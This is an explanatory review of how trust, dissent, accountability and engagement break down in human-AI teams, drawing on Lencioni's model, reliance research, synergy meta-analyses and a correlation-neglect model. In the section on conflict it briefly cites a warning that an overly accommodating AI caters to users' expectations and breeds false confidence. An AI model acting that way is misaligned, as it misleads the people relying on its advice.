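# Trust, accountability and engagement breakdowns in human-AI teams

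## How human teams fail, and what changes when one member is an AI

A team is a group whose members hold different roles, depend on one another's work and share a goal. Teams regularly achieve less than their members could, and a recurring pattern of behaviour that causes this is called a team dysfunction. Members may distrust one another, keep disagreements to themselves, avoid accountability for the group's decisions, or stop caring whether the result is good. Psychologists and management writers have described such patterns in all-human groups for decades. As AI systems take on more group work, researchers have begun to ask which of these patterns occur in human-AI teams, where one or more people work with an AI on a shared task.

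An AI can join the work as a decision aid or as a teammate. A decision aid gives a recommendation, score or draft that a person accepts, changes or rejects. A typical example is software that marks suspicious tissue for a doctor reading a scan. An AI is a teammate if it has its own part in the task or conversation, or if an employer or experimenter presents it as a member of the team. The same software can be either, and some experimenters change only the label.

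### Lencioni's five dysfunctions

Patrick Lencioni's *The Five Dysfunctions of a Team* (2002) is a widely read business book about team failure. Lencioni, a management consultant, tells the story of Kathryn Petersen, the new chief executive of a fictional technology company. The company has more cash and better technology than its competitors but trails two of them in revenue and customer growth. Petersen tells the executives that they are not functioning as a team, and draws a triangle of five dysfunctions, from absence of trust at the bottom to inattention to results at the top.

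Each layer of Lencioni's pyramid is meant to produce the one above it. He uses "trust" narrowly, to mean a willingness to admit mistakes, weaknesses and the need for help, in the confidence that colleagues will not exploit the admission. People without that confidence guard what they say, and the team develops a fear of conflict, with veiled remarks and artificial harmony in place of argument. People who never argued their case then fail to commit to the decision, though they may pretend to agree in the meeting. Lencioni thinks most reasonable people can accept losing an argument if the others heard them and took their point seriously. Lack of commitment leads to avoidance of accountability, because it is awkward to confront a colleague over a plan that nobody clearly agreed to. Once members stop confronting one another, each is free to put ego, career or department ahead of the common goal,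 which Lencioni calls inattention to results.

Lencioni presented his model in a fable and ran no study to show that the five dysfunctions occur together or that one causes the next. The organisational psychologists Gordon Curphy and Robert Hogan find useful insights in the model, but object that the book is fiction and its practical advice lacks empirical support. For instance, they doubt that the personal disclosure exercises Lencioni recommends will build trust in a team that already works badly.

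In a survey of school teams in Riverside, California, the five characteristics correlated strongly with team effectiveness. Such correlations only weakly support the chain, because people who think their team is doing well tend to rate everything about it favourably. The questionnaire that Lencioni (2007) published to accompany the model has the same weakness. It averages members' ratings of 38 statements into five scores, which show how members see their team but not what caused what.

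The order of the chain is also open to dispute. *We Hold Ourselves Accountable*, a study of accountability in teams, set out to test the reverse order, in which accountability midway through a team's life predicts more trust and commitment at the end. The researchers also assume that accountability emerges alongside other team dynamics when a team starts work, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If they are right, a team could start at almost any level of Lencioni's triangle. The five dysfunctions are best treated as a list of things to look for.

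### From the fable to concepts that researchers measure

Each of the five dysfunctions has a related concept in the research literature. Absence of trust relates to interpersonal trust, the willingness to depend on another person who could let one down. Fear of conflict corresponds to a lack of dissent and to low psychological safety, meaning that members don't share a belief that they can speak up or admit mistakes without punishment. Lack of commitment is closest to weak team identification, where identification is the extent to which members treat the team's successes and failures as their own. Avoidance of accountability corresponds to diffusion of responsibility, in which each party feels less answerable because others share the task. Inattention to results relates to social loafing, putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone.

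| Lencioni's dysfunction | Researched concept | What to look for in a team with an AI | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of trust | Interpersonal trust | People take questions and admissions of error to the AI, or to a private channel, instead of to colleagues | Questionnaire on willingness to depend on colleagues |
| Fear of conflict | Psychological safety and dissent | A member who doubts the AI's answer stays silent once others accept it | Questionnaire on whether speaking up is safe; count of objections voiced |
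| Lack of commitment | Team identification | Members approve a plan the AI drafted and then do not act on it | Questionnaire on belonging; private opinion compared with public vote |
| Avoidance of accountability | Diffusion of responsibility | After a bad decision, each person points to the AI or to whoever approved its output | Ratings of one's own share of responsibility; whether anyone corrects a visible error |
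| Inattention to results | Social loafing | Members pass on the AI's work unchecked | Effort or output in the team compared with the same work done alone |

The matches are loose, and some of the differences matter. Someone can identify strongly with a team and still think its current plan is foolish. Lencioni's accountability means colleagues confronting each other, whereas diffusion of responsibility happens in each person's mind. The last row fits worst, because Lencioni worries about people who work hard for themselves, while a loafer does not work hard. When a team includes an AI, the broader term "disengagement from results" is more useful. It means handing over or accepting work without considering whether it is right or serves the team's goal, which a busy, ambitious person can do as easily as an idle one.

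Trust and psychological safety have standard questionnaires, but accountability is less well covered. *We Hold Ourselves Accountable* cites a 2017 review in which Hall and colleagues found no validated measure of accountability to anyone other than top management. The existing scales therefore did not cover accountability to teammates, which is the kind Lencioni had in mind.

A limited literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that tests Lencioni's five dysfunctions as a set in human-AI teams. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. It introduces a benchmark with eight dimensions of teamwork, each aimed at one way a team can go wrong. In every test, a teammate creates a problem, such as a conflict or a drift away from the goal, and the researchers score whether the AI model behaves as a good team member should, according to the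 teamwork literature. The scores measure the AI's conduct, not whether the people around it trust one another, speak up or check the work. The evidence on those questions addresses each concept separately.

### Why the human model does not carry over automatically

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists as its first research gap that nobody yet knows whether models of human teaming suit human-AI teams. The doubt is reasonable, because every link in Lencioni's chain depends on a human motive, such as fear of looking weak, the wish to be heard or dread of an awkward conversation. Colleagues cannot shame an AI, cut its bonus or let it down. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI agents impose less social and emotional burden than human teammates and may be more compliant in a conflict. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) notes that the social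 fabric that binds human teams is missing from work with AI agents.

An AI member could make productive conflict in a team more or less likely. Contradicting an AI carries no social risk, so fear of conflict ought to ease, at least between a person and the AI. But an AI that readily gives way does little to test people's ideas. Lou and colleagues warn that an overly accommodating AI can cater to its users' expectations and so create false confidence. A team could then end up with what Lencioni calls artificial harmony, even though nobody in it fears conflict.

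Correcting an AI teammate also differs from correcting a human colleague, who will remember the rebuke and may mind it. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of workplace teams that had an AI agent in their shared chat, one participant described telling the agent to stop responding so much. The agent agreed, but the participant had no idea where in its memory the instruction had gone.

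"Trust" and "accountability" mean little in a human-AI team unless the speaker says who or what they refer to. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, ask every study of trust to specify whether it means trust in the AI, a human teammate, the mixed team, or the organisation that uses the system. A nurse may trust a diagnostic program but distrust both the doctor who keeps overruling it and the hospital that bought it to save on staff. Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, describe a further possibility they call "trust ambiguity", in which team members lose confidence in both the AI's output and their own judgement after the AI makes errors.

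Trust also differs from reliance, which is the act of following the AI's output. Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, by questionnaire, and they measure reliance by watching what people do. A hurried clerk can distrust a program and follow it anyway. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to use an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one cause of over-reliance.

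Accountability means having to justify a decision to someone who can question, correct or sanction it. Shi and colleagues conclude that logging the AI's output is not enough, because someone with the standing to challenge the decision must be able to see the log and act on it. An AI cannot bear full responsibility for a decision, as Lou and colleagues observe, so the person who accepted the output, a manager, or the organisation that installed the system must answer for it. A team that has not settled who will answer has a gap in accountability that an all-human team would not have in the same form.

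Some breakdowns fit none of the five categories. The National Academies describe a study in which a three-member crew, one of them a synthetic teammate, controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The synthetic teammate could communicate in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what information the others would need. They had to ask for it each time, which delayed the work on targets. The human members then stopped anticipating what others needed too, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. A checklist based on human boardrooms would have missed this problem, because nobody was afraid, uncommitted or self-serving.

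### One person taking advice, or several people around an AI

Lencioni's five dysfunctions are all relations between people. A single person with a decision aid can rely on it too much or too little, or stop paying attention, but has no colleague to distrust and no meeting to stay silent in. The National Academies note that two members technically make a team, though most research on teams concerns three or more. Yet researchers use the word "team" both for one person with a decision aid and for a group of people working together.

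Shi and colleagues measured how much confusion this causes. They picked 86 papers from a map of 419 titles and abstracts and read them in full. Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 looked like core studies, which offer direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After the full reading, they removed 36 of those 74 from the core. Sixteen could inform ideas about mechanism but reported no suitable arrangement, 12 were background or theory, and for eight the readers could not tell who had worked with whom. They also added to the core four of the other 12 papers, which had looked marginal.

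Whether a study used team or collaboration terms was a poor guide to whether it involved several people working together. Such terms described the outcomes in 14 of 27 studies of one person with one AI and in 20 of 23 studies of several people working as peers. Two medical examples show the problem with pooling these two kinds of study. In one, endoscopists looked at videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Only the intensive-care study can provide evidence about whether clinicians speak up to one another.

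Only 20 of the 86 papers reported who could see the AI's output, and this may be the finding with the widest consequences. A recommendation that one person sees privately can mislead that person. On a shared screen, the group may argue over the same recommendation, or nobody may want to contradict it. If a manager can see it too, it may serve as a monitoring record. For most of the papers, readers cannot tell which of these situations the participants were in.

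Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover varied arrangements, so their counts do not estimate how common the problem is in the field. The classification also took considerable judgement. Before the lead researchers settled the disputed cases, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in nine of 16 papers and another pair in seven of 15. The keyword rule used to count team terms cannot distinguish outcomes a study measured from those it only mentioned. Still, 36 of 74 is a large shift, and skimming the papers does not correct it. In four runs, two AI models classified the same papers from titles, abstracts and other surface information. All four runs agreed on the human arrangement for 59 papers, but 20 of those answers contradicted the full-text labels.

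In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teaming into five types of team. The teams included one person and a face-recognition system deciding who may enter a building, and two people and an AI flying a reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli had already excluded 111 of 252 papers because they used the term "human-AI teaming" only to describe the performance of a system that included humans and AI, and gave no further detail about the set-up.

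When a team includes several people, an AI can change how they treat one another. Some participants in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* moved from the shared chat to private chats without the agent, in one case to discuss hiring decisions and in another simply to keep some autonomy. These accounts come from interviews, and the study did not measure how this harmed the team, but an experiment with one person and one AI could not have detected the behavior.

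### Augmentation and synergy

To say that a breakdown costs something, one needs a baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, write H for the performance of the human alone, AI for the AI alone and HAI for the combination, and define two standards:

$$\text{Augmentation: } HAI > H$$

$$\text{Synergy: } HAI > \max(H, AI)$$

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if the person does better with the AI than without it, and synergy if the combination beats whichever of the two is better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. That is considerable augmentation, but the AI alone was more accurate. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, with an AI that was also 73% accurate, people alone scored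 81% and the combination 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, restate the two standards as probabilities of a correct answer, and their notation makes it easy to see where errors of reliance do their damage. Take a yes-or-no question, and record for each case whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. So 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the final decision was right. Suppose also that when person and AI agree, their shared answer stands. The cases of agreement then cancel out, and what remains is:

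$$HAI > AI \text{ exactly when } \Pr(101) > \Pr(010)$$

$$HAI > H \text{ exactly when } \Pr(011) > \Pr(100)$$

A human-AI team beats the AI alone when people overrule the AI correctly more often than they overrule it wrongly. The team beats the person alone when people switch to a right answer from the AI more often than they abandon their own right answer for a wrong one. Synergy requires both conditions. A 100 case, where a person gives up a correct judgement to follow a faulty AI, counts against the second condition and is also a missed chance to add to the first.

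Most experiments can't show whether a human-AI team outperforms the better of its two members, because they don't measure the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 included that measurement. On average, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. For the 171 effect sizes that allowed the stricter comparison, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

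To apply the formulas to a team of several people, we must decide what to count as H. Vaccaro and colleagues used the individual human as the unit in their 2024 analysis. If three people work with an AI, the fair comparison is the same three people working together without it. Comparing them with one person alone would credit the AI with the other two people's contributions and hide any harm the AI did to how the three work together.

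## Too little and too much trust in the AI's advice

In Lencioni's model, colleagues can trust each other too little but not too much, and nothing in his pyramid corresponds to admitting mistakes too freely. People can trust an AI's advice too little or too much, because even a good AI is sometimes wrong. A person who follows all of its advice accepts its errors, while a person who rejects whatever looks odd also rejects some correct advice. More trust across the board would mean less correct advice is rejected but more errors are accepted. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, therefore describe the aim as an appropriate level of trust, at which people follow accurate outputs and depart from inaccurate ones.

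Nearly all the evidence on this comes from one person working with one decision aid.

### From the AI's reliability to the final decision

A person has to act on an AI's advice before it changes a result. The person judges how reliable the AI is on the task and decides in each case whether to follow its advice, and those decisions determine how accurate the two are together. The AI can give wrong advice, and the person can misjudge its reliability or make the wrong decision about whether to follow it.

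An AI's accuracy figure holds only for cases like those it was tested on. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, trained a program to judge whether a car's market value was above $15,000, and it was right on 98% of its test cases. They then altered some of the input data to provoke errors, and the program was right on only half of the cases used in their experiment. Someone who applied the 98% figure to those cases would have overestimated the program's accuracy.

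Few people can check an AI's accuracy directly, so they infer it from what they can see. One clue is whether the AI's output conflicts with their own reading of the evidence. Hunsicker and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs, with an AI's suitability score beside each. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. People trusted the AI less after the inaccurate scores, and their own ratings differed more from those scores. Answers to a questionnaire on violated expectations statistically accounted for the whole effect on trust, but Hunsicker and colleagues made expectations central only while writing the paper, after registering a different plan. This clue helps only people who can judge a CV well enough to notice the conflict.

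People's general attitudes to AI may also affect how well they use its advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance that was correct half the time. Some participants were told the guidance came from an AI, and others that it came from people. In the "AI" group, participants with more favourable views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The researchers found no such link in the "human" group, but they analysed the groups separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference than comparing them directly. The label made no significant difference to how often people followed the guidance, with averages of 48.4 of the 80 faces in the "AI" group and 46.9 in the "human" group.

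Someone may believe the AI is usually right and still be sure it is wrong about a particular applicant, so a belief about its general reliability does not settle what to do in each case. Seeing the AI's answer can also push people to answer when they would otherwise have held back. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 863 participants, AI advice cut the rate at which people suspended judgement by 30 percentage points and cut accuracy by 17 points when nothing was at stake. Adding stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to about 11 points but did not significantly change the effect on suspending judgement.

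### The accuracy of the pair

Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *r* be the probability that the final answer is right when the AI is right, and *s* the probability that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong. Since the AI is either right or wrong on every case, the accuracy of the pair is:

$$P(\text{final answer right}) = ar + (1-a)s$$

Under-reliance lowers *r* and over-reliance lowers *s*. On a yes-or-no question, 1 − *r* is exactly the rate at which the person rejects right advice, and 1 − *s* is exactly the rate at which they follow wrong advice. With more than two options, 1 − *s* also includes cases where the person rejects the AI's wrong answer but picks another wrong one.

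Take an AI that is right 85% of the time, with *r* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.30:

$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.765 + 0.045 = 0.81$$

The pair is four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the person corrects 45 of the AI's 150 errors but replaces 85 of its 850 correct answers with wrong ones. This happens even though accepting nine out of ten correct recommendations and catching nearly a third of the errors doesn't sound like bad judgement.

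Campagner and colleagues' condition for beating the AI, that rescued errors must outnumber spoiled answers, then becomes:

$$(1-a)s > a(1-r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > 1 - \frac{(1-a)s}{a}$$

With *a* = 0.85 and *s* = 0.30, *r* has to exceed 1 − 0.045/0.85, or about 0.947, so the person can reject at most about one in nineteen correct recommendations.

A person who follows all of the AI's advice has *r* = 1 and *s* = 0, and scores exactly *a*. To do better, people have to tell good advice from bad, and the formula shows that they can make fewer mistakes in doing so as the AI improves. If they catch 30% of its errors, *r* has to exceed 0.80 for an AI that is right 60% of the time, and 0.984 for one that is right 95% of the time.

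In the face experiment, people followed correct AI guidance on 30.5 of 40 faces and incorrect guidance on 17.9 of 40, so *r* was 0.76 and *s* was 0.55. With *a* = 0.50, the formula gives 0.66, the accuracy Pearson and colleagues report. People were selective in using the guidance, and their accuracy was well above that of the guidance itself. But the benchmark from an earlier study, in which people judged such faces without guidance, was 0.67, so using the guidance selectively did not make them more accurate than having no guidance.

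### What the pooled experiments show

The standard benchmark is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 370 effect sizes in 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, which is called augmentation. The combination did worse by 0.23 than the better of the human and the AI alone, so on average there was no synergy, which means outperforming both.

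The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the estimate was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero, and it was based on only 34 effect sizes. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance.

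Results differed more by whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI by 0.54. Skilled people may be better at knowing when to overrule the AI, as the 2024 paper suggests. But part of the difference may also follow from the formula, because a highly accurate AI leaves people few errors to correct and many right answers to overrule by mistake.

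*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, which tells participants which answers were right. When people saw explanations of the AI's output but got no feedback, synergy was clearly negative. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, though its interval includes zero.

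If Berger and colleagues are right, the 2024 average is less a measure of people's ability to work with AI than a result of experiments that give them no way to calibrate their trust. That is plausible, since people can't learn when to overrule an adviser without finding out when it was wrong. But the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Many real jobs also provide little feedback. A recruiter, for example, seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

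The other synthesis is *AutoAnalysis*, in which Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents collect and code experiments on generative AI. The shortfall in synergy was no smaller than in the 2024 analysis, even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better performance against both baselines. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone, a link the 2024 analysis had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory because studies that divide the work may also differ in their tasks or participants.

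| Experiments | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2020–2023 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | same |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 | same |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 | same |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | same |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | Berger and colleagues |
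| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | same |
| Generative AI | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | Vaccaro and colleagues, *AutoAnalysis* |

The experiments behind these averages vary greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to what will happen in any single workplace. The shortfall in synergy also matters less where the AI may not decide alone. If the law requires a doctor to sign the diagnosis, the hospital can only choose between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, and on average people perform better with AI than without it.

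### Stated trust and actual reliance

Trying to fix under-reliance by making people trust the AI more, or over-reliance by making them trust it less, assumes that the trust people report determines what they do. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that measured people's stated trust and their behavior separately.

The 298 participants who finished the study imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw grades and background data for 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each outcome and was right for 11 of the 15. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others gave an answer first, then saw the prediction and could change their minds. Within each half, some also saw the three features that best supported the prediction. Afterwards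 everyone filled in a questionnaire on their trust in the AI.

Stated trust and the rate of agreement with the AI correlated at only 0.25, so stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Agreement is a crude measure of reliance, because people whose own judgement matches the AI's will agree with it without relying on it. A cleaner measure is how often participants who gave their own answer first switched when the AI disagreed, and this also correlated with stated trust at 0.25. People who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it just as much.

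Other studies find links between trust and reliance that vary in strength but are mostly modest. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust to predict reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher overall correlation of 0.43 between stated trust and following the AI's recommendation, but negative correlations within the separate explanation conditions, so the overall figure is hard to interpret. In the face experiment, people who said they had always used the guidance went along with it on an average of 49.7 of 80 faces, hardly more than those who said they sometimes used it.

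Convenience may partly explain why people rely on AI they say they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who thought aloud and gave interviews about answers from AI and human experts. They were sceptical of the AI, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, because approaching an expert is socially harder than typing a question. Finding that staff are sceptical of an AI in a survey therefore tells an organisation little about how often they follow its advice.

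Spillner and colleagues also tested a popular safeguard, which is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This should lead them to think for themselves and follow fewer wrong recommendations, and an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found such a benefit. In Spillner and colleagues' study, however, participants who answered first followed wrong advice significantly more often. The researchers suggest that these participants were more open to the AI's suggestion because they had already spent time on their own answer. This surprising result rests on only four AI errors, on the same four students for everyone, and the answers had no real consequences. The study therefore shows that the safeguard can fail, but not that it usually backfires.

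Participants' final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction scored 67% on their initial answers. Participants also agreed with the AI 73% of the time, so in the formula *r* was about 0.82 and *s* about 0.5. They caught about half of the AI's errors, many more than in the worked example, but rejected enough correct predictions to cancel the benefit.

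### Why explanations can cut both ways

Explanations are usually proposed as a way to help people tell good advice from bad. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.19 between explainability and trust. Helping people notice the AI's errors matters more than raising trust, and the applicant study by Hunsicker and colleagues suggests that explanations do not help with this. Explanations hardly affected how closely people followed the AI's scores when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people who saw explanations followed them more closely than people who did not.

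To find out why, Matschak and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from the AI, whose accuracy they had lowered to 50%. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. No participant learned whether their answers were correct. The researchers counted harmful switches, in which a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (100 in Campagner and colleagues' notation), and helpful switches, in which a person gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one (011).

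Explanations made the program seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was related to harmful switches along three paths. Directly, it went with fewer of them (−0.255), as designers of explanations would hope. It also went with greater trust in the program's competence (0.796), which in turn went with more harmful switches (0.265). And people who found the program transparent held it more responsible for the outcome (0.664), which also went with more harmful switches (0.327). Multiplying along each path and adding up gives the total:

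$$-0.255 + (0.796 \times 0.265) + (0.664 \times 0.327) \approx +0.173$$

The two indirect paths outweigh the direct one, so overall, people who found the program more transparent made more harmful switches. Perceived transparency had a similar total association with helpful switches (0.174), but neither trust nor responsibility explained it.

The experiment supports only part of this account of how an explanation can both inform people and lull them. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but measured trust, responsibility and perceived transparency with a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just followed the program on several cars might then rate it as competent and responsible, so the causation could run the other way. The effect of the explanations also looks small. Seeing them raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, and multiplying that by the total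 of 0.173 gives about 0.03. The raw correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

Across advice with and without explanations, participants made on average 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones over the 12 cars. The human-AI pair therefore failed Campagner and colleagues' condition for beating the human alone, and participants would have done slightly better without the program.

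### Counting the same evidence twice

People can trust an AI exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still misuse its advice, by treating it as an independent second opinion when the AI has seen the same evidence they have. Economists call this correlation neglect. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a disease. A shadow on the scan favours disease by four to one, and the patient's history counts against it by five to one. The combined odds are four to five, so the radiologist leans towards "no disease". An AI that has looked only at the scan then reports odds of four to one in favour of disease. The report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist's odds should stay at four to five. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplies the odds by four again to get sixteen to five, and abandons a sound judgement.

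A group at MIT has built a theory around this mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for how badly the person combines the two. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the added value. The fuller version, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), adds a measure of trust and tests the model on data.

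In the model by Kong and colleagues, a question comes with a pool of cues. The person sees some of them, the AI sees some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each side sums up its cues as log odds, ℓ_H for the human and ℓ_A for the AI. A person who ignores the overlap entirely decides by the sign of

$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A$$

where β is trust, the weight the person gives to the AI's information. At β = 1 the person applies no discount. An ideal reasoner would adjust both weights for the overlap. Such a reasoner never loses accuracy by seeing the AI's advice and never does worse than the AI alone.

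Kong and colleagues derive three regions for people who neglect the overlap. In the first, the overlap is large (λ > 1 − β/2) and the AI is fairly weak, so its advice lowers the person's accuracy because it mostly repeats information the person already has. With a somewhat better AI, the pair beats both the human and the AI. With a strong enough AI, the AI alone is best, because the person's poor weighting only adds noise. Low trust reduces the double counting, which protects people from a weak and repetitive AI. But it also wastes a strong AI's information, so the AI alone becomes the best option at a lower level of AI accuracy.

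In the model, double counting does modest harm. If a person who is right 76% of the time alone works with an AI that is right 69% of the time, with an overlap of 0.9 and trust of 1, the formula puts the pair's accuracy at about 75%. Even with complete overlap, which is the worst case, a person whose trust is 1 loses at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Larger losses occur only if the person also trusts the AI too much.

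Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had one of two AI models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 315 workers who answered alone, saw the AI's response, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% before seeing the response to 82% after. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85%, below the 88% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama scored about 79%, the same as Llama alone.

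The workers' main mistake was trusting the AI too little. Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285, meaning people gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. They could rule out complete neglect of the overlap, but could not establish from the data how aware of it people were. The overlap was small anyway, at an estimated 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At the measured level of trust, advice does harm only when the overlap exceeds about 0.86.

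In the data, AI advice raised accuracy by 21 points, and people relied on it too little. The press accounts give a different impression. MIT's announcement, republished by Life Science Network as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, opens with the theory, warning that even the most capable AI won't improve people's accuracy if they don't realise it is telling them what they already know. Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, calls such an AI "just an echo chamber".

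Even the estimate of a quarter may overstate the workers' fault. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's information on each question by how often it answered correctly in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one response and could not know that figure, so some of their caution may have been reasonable. Kong and colleagues also simulated a decision rule that benefits from knowing the figure. It picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule sided with GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who had read Llama's reasoning, which the rule could not take into account.

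Kong and colleagues conclude from the model that an organisation should withhold the AI's advice when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what people know, show it when the AI is moderately strong, and let the AI decide alone once it is strong enough. They also recommend that developers train an AI on what its users tend to miss, because among equally accurate AIs, one that overlaps less with what users know helps more. Organisations should not aim for full trust in every case, since some distrust is protective when the AI is weak and repetitive.

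The advice on training is the easiest to accept because it applies to any user who neglects the overlap, whatever their level of trust. The case for withholding advice is still theoretical, because nothing in ChatBench came close to the conditions where it applies. Radiology would be a better test, since doctor and AI often read the same image. Kong and colleagues explain how to estimate their model there but have not done so. Letting the AI decide alone would have gained about three points with GPT-4o. But the model measures only accuracy, and Kong and colleagues warn that a mistaken recommendation to automate could do harm in medicine or hiring.

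## Trust and attention between the human members

An AI can give good advice and still harm a team if the people in it start paying less attention to one another. When an AI posts often in a group chat, it takes up turns that colleagues might have used to answer each other. People may also ask it questions they used to ask a colleague, and may later pick up its words and topics when they talk among themselves.

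*Collaborating with AI Agents* offers some evidence that the exchanges being lost are useful. Pairs of people who engaged in more interpersonal talk tended to be more productive, perhaps because it built rapport, while people paired with an AI did better when they simply told it what to do. Asking a colleague for help also maintains a relationship that the asker may need later, which asking an AI does not.

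### An AI that talks more than anyone else

Nixon, Choi and colleagues looked for this loss in an experiment reported in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026) and described in detail in SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). Students at the University of California, Irvine, had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber as a storm approached. They also had to justify the decision to the authority that would approve it. Midway through, the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and not registered a route. Seventeen teams had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, presented as a teammate called "Clever Lamarr".

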